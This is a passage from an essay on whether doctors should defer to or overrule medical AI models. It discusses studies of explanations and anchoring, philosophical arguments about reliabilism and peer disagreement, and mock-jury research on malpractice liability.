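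Larger studies have found mixed effects of explanations on average accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations, a significant gain, although 20 of them did worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, then to 88.5% with heat maps, but the second gain was not significant. These averages do not show whether anyone became better at spotting a wrong model.

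### Judging before seeing the model's answer

People who see a model's answer first may use it as a starting point and look for evidence that fits, an effect called *anchoring*. Xu and colleagues tested this by asking half their participants to judge each image before seeing the model's prediction, then revise their answer. The other half saw the prediction first, then reconsidered with it hidden.

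Final accuracy was about the same in both orders for lay people and physicians. Seeing the prediction first raised the share of lay people classed as deferential by an average of 8.4 points, but this was not significant after adjustment. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, with text. The preprint's abstract states that seeing the prediction first led to worse outcomes when the model was wrong, a stronger claim than these results support. Columbia DBMI also reports that physicians deferred more when they saw the model's answer first, but that finding may depend on the same imperfect measure of deference.

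Judging a case first can also make people less willing to accept good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctor formed a hypothesis but barely helped afterwards. A doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may resist correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* notes that interfaces designed to make people think before accepting an answer reduce over-reliance but are often less convenient and less popular.

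Asking for the doctor's judgement first also records any disagreement with the model, a benefit that accuracy scores don't capture. If a radiologist recalls a patient after seeing the model's flag, nobody can tell whether she would have recalled the patient anyway. In Aberdeen, the disputed flags were identifiable only because the ordinary readers had already passed those mammograms.

### When the experts themselves may be wrong

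All these experiments needed an answer key to show when people were right to follow the model. For the chest X-rays, it came from three radiologists. If the model had detected something that all three missed, a participant who believed it would have counted as over-reliant. The radiologists would also have rated an explanation poorly if it described evidence they could not see. For the skin images, the diagnoses came from experts or biopsies. A biopsy can show that every doctor was wrong about a mole, but the researchers did not examine such cases separately.

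The ultrasound study comes closest to testing a model that outperforms the experts. The model's average error was 9.4 days, compared with 23.5 for the clinicians working alone. Even with explanations, the clinicians ignored model estimates that were better than their own about twice as often as they relied on worse ones. Their appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% when they saw explanations, but this change could be due to chance. Sonographers also don't normally estimate a fetus's age by eye, so they may respond differently when a model contradicts them on a task they know well.

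Old mammograms would allow a more direct test. Researchers could collect images that radiologists had passed but a model had flagged, some from women who later developed cancer at the flagged spot and some from women who stayed healthy. They could then show the flagged images, with or without explanations, to new radiologists who didn't know what had happened to the women. The explanations would have helped if they increased recalls among the women who later had cancer and reduced them among those who did not. If recalls rose in both groups, the explanations would only have persuaded radiologists to follow the model, whether or not it was right.

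## Whether to defer to a model that cannot give reasons

When a model gives no explanation, or one that doesn't help, its past performance may be all that supports its answer. The argument for believing the answer anyway runs as follows:

1. A good track record is a reason to believe a source, even one that can't give reasons.
2. The model has a better record than the expert on cases like this one.
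3. Nothing specific to this case counts against the model's answer.
4. So people should believe the model over the expert.

People reason this way about instruments every day. A nurse believes a tested thermometer over her own hand on a patient's forehead, though she may not know how the sensor works. Philosophers have argued about whether reliability can substitute for reasons, but when a model contradicts an expert, it is usually harder to show that the model's track record covers the case at hand.

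### Reliability without reasons

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman, who is a reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the US president is in New York. BonJour concluded that Norman is irrational to hold this belief, because as far as Norman can tell it is only a hunch. Keith Lehrer told a similar story in 1990 about a Mr Truetemp. A surgeon has secretly implanted an accurate thermometer in Truetemp's head, and the device makes him think, correctly, that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer argued that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, because he has no idea where the thought came from or whether such thoughts are usually right.

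Both stories are objections to *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue that people who accept the outputs of machine learning implicitly adopt this theory. They illustrate it with two bird-watchers who correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert is matching the bird to long experience, so her belief is justified even though she couldn't describe the mental process behind it.

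Chick sexers are another favourite example. In the usual telling, they sort chicks correctly without knowing how. But unlike Norman, they can learn whether they were right, because the chicks grow up. A sexer who knows she has usually been right has a reason to trust her next verdict, even if she can't point to anything on the chick that supports it.

The same is true of someone else who knows the record. Suppose a friend of Norman's has written down 200 of his hunches and found that 190 were right. The friend has good evidence for the next hunch, but Norman, who hasn't seen the notes, has none. A hospital that has tested a model on its own patients is in the friend's position, while a doctor who believes an untested model that happens to be accurate is in Norman's. The thought experiments give no reason to reject a well-tested model, but they suggest that a model's accuracy doesn't justify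 believing it without evidence of that accuracy.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of reliabilism for medical AI. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses and argue that doctors can justifiably believe its results if the program is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculations. They accept four kinds of evidence of reliability:

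- comparisons of its results with known solutions and experimental data,
- tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model,
- a history of successes and failures in use, and
- the judgement of experts.

People can look up and cite all of these, so this position requires more of doctors than the theory BonJour attacked. The last item causes a problem in a dispute, though, because if experts' approval is part of the case for a model, an expert's objection must weaken that case at least a little.

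Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can replace evidence of reliability. If a second program explains the first, nobody can fully survey the second either, so people need evidence that it is reliable too. This is a good argument against trusting an untested heat map, but it has less force against a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short scoring sheet. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent on this, since they elsewhere call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for trustworthy results.

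The philosopher Alex John London draws on medical practice to warn that when people value explanations above careful testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted" (quoted in *Putting explainable AI in context*). Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone understood how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium is still unclear, as Funer (2022) recounts in *The Deception of Certainty*.

Critics reply that a drug's record transfers to new patients more readily than a model's. Véliz and colleagues note that aspirin works by the same mechanism everywhere, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a critic who cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. The model outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but it could not grade many images from a hospital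 in Thailand because of poor lighting. Another critic says that a doctor can decide against lithium for a patient whose age or ethnicity was rare in the trials. The review answers that a doctor can compare a patient with a model's training data in the same way. This requires the developer to disclose who was in the data. These objections do not refute London's main point, because they concern whether a good record still applies to a new patient, not whether a record can justify belief at all.

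### Whether the record covers the disputed case

A model's track record is an average over all cases, and the cases on which it disagrees with an expert are rarely typical. Even when every case is equally hard, a model that is right 95% of the time may be right in only 68% of its disagreements with an expert who is right 90% of the time. If some cases are harder for the model than for the expert, its average accuracy can be a much more misleading guide to which of them is right when they disagree.

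Suppose 950 of 1,000 images are ordinary and 50 are unusual, perhaps because of a rare implant, and each poses a yes-or-no question.

| | Ordinary images (950) | Unusual images (50) | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 98% | 40% | 95% |
| Expert's accuracy | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Share on which they disagree | 12% | 56% | 14% |
| Share of disagreements in which the model is right | 84% | 14% | 70% |

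If the doctor's and the model's errors are independent within each group of images, the unusual images make up 5% of the total but 20% of the disagreements. The model is more accurate overall and is right in most disagreements, but a doctor who deferred to it on an unusual image would usually be wrong.

To use the table, we need to know which group an image belongs to, but each image belongs to many groups. A mammogram might come from a new scanner and a woman under 50 with dense breasts. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's argument that any claim about reliability needs a method for choosing the range of cases over which to measure it. A narrow range is more relevant but contains fewer past cases, so the estimate is less certain. For a disputed image, the most useful range is usually earlier disputes of the same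 kind, such as mammograms that the model flagged and the radiologists passed.

A system's perfect record can be no evidence that it will work under different conditions. Durán gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance system reused software that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the format the software used to store it. The resulting error sent the rocket off course. No number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have shown that the software would handle this velocity.

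The philosopher Paul Humphreys concludes that one sufficiently serious error can show that a system is unreliable, even if it barely changes the success rate. A face-recognition system that places an innocent person at a crime scene might be an example. Durán replies that such errors occur when a check is missing, wrong or inadequate, and that formal verification of the software would have caught the Ariane fault. How much a single error should matter depends on its cause. If the cause will recur in similar cases, the error is evidence about all of them, but a chance mistake of the kind already reflected in the success rate adds little evidence.

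Records also go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that learns to diagnose more serious cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the algorithm may overestimate the severity of nearby patients' cancers for years. Its mistakes would be hard to notice, because a patient who has unnecessary surgery looks like a patient whom surgery saved. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomized trials could reveal this overtreatment.

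Hanhart and Zohar (2026) go further in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*. They argue that even an AUROC of 0.96, which the best systems for diabetic eye disease achieve in real use, entails nothing about whether the system has classified a particular patient correctly. This is strictly true, but it is equally true of a clinical trial or a radiologist's years of experience, which also come from other patients. A track record still makes some answers more probable than others, provided the patient resembles the people researchers tested the system on.

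### Whether the expert may count the answer against the model

A radiologist who sees normal tissue where a model has flagged cancer may think the flag itself shows the model is unreliable in this case. Philosophers have studied this reasoning in work on *peer disagreement*, which is about how people should respond when someone equally well informed and competent disagrees with them.

David Christensen's standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first friend can't reasonably dismiss the second's answer on the grounds that the right answer is $43, because the second could make the same argument for $45. Under Christensen's *independence principle*, people should not use the reasoning behind their own belief about a disputed question to assess how reliable someone else's belief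 about it is.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) cautions that it is unclear what would make a machine an expert's peer. But even if the model is not her peer, the principle that an expert shouldn't use a disputed judgment to dismiss evidence against it can still apply. A radiologist violates it if she reasons "this tissue is normal, so the model is wrong, so I can ignore it." If she does this every time, the model's flags can never lead her to correct a mistaken reading.

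Many radiologists seem to react roughly this way. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about a tool for detecting bleeding inside the skull. About half said they trusted it when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. They may not have broken the independence principle, though. Only 18.5% thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, so many may have learned from experience that the flags they disputed were usually wrong. They can use that track record without assuming that they have read the current scan correctly.

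The usual objection to the independence principle is that some answers are too absurd to take seriously. If the second friend says that each person owes $450, more than the whole bill, the first can surely dismiss it. Christensen agrees but thinks the principle allows this, because the first friend knows that she isn't joking or badly confused and can't be as sure about the second. This reason for doubt doesn't depend on her own sum.

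The corresponding worry with a machine is a fault, such as a misplaced decimal point or another patient's file. Suppose a program recommends ten times the usual dose of a drug. One patient in 100,000 needs that dose, while faults produce the same recommendation for ten in 100,000. Even if the program is always right when there is no fault, 10 of every 11 such recommendations are errors. A doctor can calculate this without relying on her own opinion about this patient's dose.

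A model's flag on a normal-looking mammogram can be right, because some cancers do appear later at sites where radiologists can see nothing. The radiologist can reasonably doubt the flag because most such flags are false alarms, but not merely because she sees nothing there.

An expert can also have information that the model lacks. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that suggested cancer treatments, was trained on data from a single New York hospital. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* (de Boer and Kudina, 2022) reports that oncologists in Taiwan noticed that its advice followed American prescribing habits, although Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses to reduce side effects. This gave the oncologists a specific reason to reject the advice without assuming that their own plan was right.

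### Choosing between two experts when one is a machine

Patients, and doctors from other specialities, often can't judge the disputed image. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can still use four of these in some form when one of the experts is a model that gives no reasons.

| Evidence | Human expert | Model without reasons |
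|---|---|---|
| Arguments on each side | Can defend a view and answer objections | None |
| Agreement from other experts | Colleagues' opinions | Other models' outputs |
| Assessments of expertise | Qualifications and licences | External validation and regulatory approval |
| Interests and biases | Money, reputation, loyalty | The developer's interests and biased training data |
| Track record | Often incomplete | Measurable on thousands of past cases |

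A model's inability to give arguments may matter less than it seems. Goldman thought that a novice who can't follow the details might still notice which expert answers the other's objections, but a skilled speaker can win an exchange while being wrong. In the experiments on moles, written explanations persuaded lay people whether or not the model was right.

Goldman regarded track records as perhaps a novice's best evidence about which expert to trust. A model can have an advantage here because a hospital can run it on every mammogram from the past decade, while few radiologists have a comparable record of the cases they cleared. But the record must measure the model's accuracy, not just its agreement with radiologists.

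Agreement from others does not always add evidence. Goldman pointed out that followers who repeat whatever their leader believes add no evidence to the leader's word. Similarly, if three models were trained on the same radiologists' labels, their agreement may add little to the evidence from one of them. The same may be true of three radiologists who had the same teachers.

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens applied the literature on disagreement to medicine in 2020. In their example, a dermatologist and an algorithm classify a patient's skin differently, with similar confidence. Grote and Berens argue that the dermatologist can't easily tell how much weight to give the algorithm's answer without knowing how it was reached. They suggest that deferring would seem reasonable, since developers probably trained the algorithm on several experts' opinions and validated it against them.

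That is a reason to believe the algorithm over one dermatologist, but not over dermatologists in general, since it may have learned their shared mistakes.

### Disagreement as a reason to investigate

Pozzi and colleagues criticize three general policies for handling disagreements: deferring to the model, letting the doctor overrule it, and asking a second doctor. They accept that each is sometimes appropriate, but they object to treating every disagreement as if exactly one side must be right. The doctor and the model may both be wrong, or both partly right.

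In their main example, which is invented, a 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor recommends close monitoring without drugs. The medical evidence is mixed, and guidelines leave the decision to the doctor. The patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and fears more bleeding, which the system may not have taken into account. Comparing the doctor's and the system's records won't settle how much risk of bleeding the patient should accept.

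Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors can believe the same reliable prediction and still disagree about what to do. If a model correctly identifies a premature baby as at high risk of sepsis, some doctors will give antibiotics at once to prevent an infection. Others will wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects.

When the dispute is about a fact, investigating often works better than deferring. The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel recommend a second opinion, which can catch an oversight, but another radiologist may share the first one's blind spot. An MRI scan or a biopsy provides evidence of a different kind.

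A doctor who can investigate further still has to decide whether to act on the model's flag. Ordering no further test in effect favors her own reading, while ordering a biopsy because of the model's flag exposes the patient to some risk. But she can act on a flag without believing it is correct. If missing a cancer does 200 times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, a scan is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer is above about 0.5%. A flag that is right only 1% of the time would then justify one.

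### Human experts are opaque too

Defenders of opaque models often reply that human experts are opaque too. A radiologist may recognize a tumour at a glance without being able to say how, and her colleagues still accept her report. Hanhart and Zohar grant this but argue that important differences remain, since colleagues can question a radiologist, disagree with her and hold her responsible. They also argue that a human's errors tend to be idiosyncratic, while a model's errors affect whole groups of patients in every hospital that uses it.

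Questioning an expert is useful because she may know something her colleagues don't. A radiologist, for example, might explain that she suspected cancer because the patient had felt a lump. But people's accounts of their own judgements can be rationalizations. We can also test a model in ways no person would tolerate, such as having it reread 100,000 old scans or judge the same image with one small patch altered.

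Doctors can sometimes investigate a disputed output even when the model gives no reasons. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study in which Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. The radiologists in only one department regularly worked out how the model's result related to their own. They were reading chest CT scans, so they could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images. Radiologists reading a single X-ray of a hand had almost nothing to investigate. In the other two departments, radiologists either accepted or dismissed the output without examining it.

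The contrast between human and machine errors is overstated, because experts can share mistakes too. Radiologists who grade knees on the same scale all leave out the same sources of pain, and experts with similar training probably have many other mistakes in common. But a widely used model can spread one mistake much further than any single doctor can. Hanhart and Zohar add that deployed diagnostic models usually don't learn from doctors who overrule them. A mistake will therefore recur unless the hospital records the objection and the developer acts on it.

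Accountability gives a doctor a motive to be careful and gives the patient someone who must answer for a mistake. But it doesn't make a particular diagnosis true, so it is a weak reason to believe a less accurate doctor over a more accurate model. It is a better reason to require a person or company to answer for the model's errors. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors already take responsibility for MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain.

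### What mock juries punish

A doctor who overrules a model may also have to defend that decision in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios report from November, describes experiments in which mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who missed something an AI system caught. Experts told Axios that few legal precedents exist.

In the main study, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible damage.

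| What the jurors learned about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and its negative results are wrong at a stated rate | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the other lawsuit, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI system had detected the cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided against the radiologist. Jurors who learned the system's error rate were less likely to fault radiologists. Bernstein suggests people tend to assume AI is always right until someone tells them otherwise.

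In both lawsuits the disease was real, so these jurors never considered a doctor who had rightly ignored a false alarm. Real lawsuits have a similar bias, because a patient with no disease has little to sue over. Suppose a radiologist overrules 100 flags, of which one is correct. She is right 99 times but could be sued for the one miss. If she orders scans for all 100 patients, 99 have an unnecessary test and she faces little legal risk. Bernstein warns that such "defensive medicine" raises costs and makes patients anxious. It would also make doctors appear to trust the model when they were only protecting themselves.

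Doctors may have less incentive to agree with AI when its advice is unconventional. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge a doctor whose chemotherapy dose had harmed a cancer patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

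| | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Rejected standard advice | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Accepted non-standard advice | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Rejected non-standard advice | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

All three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was non-standard, their ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent. The German physicians' judgments matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. This study suggests that a doctor would face no special penalty for rejecting a model that contradicts accepted practice. A missed bleed is different, since jurors may assume that any competent radiologist would have seen it. They might assume the same about a sign that no human could see.

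How doctors use a model can also affect how jurors judge them. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein and his colleagues found doctors could reduce their malpractice risk by double-checking AI results, though they may struggle to find the time.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. With that data, jurors could consider a model's error rates, and so could doctors deciding whether to overrule it.
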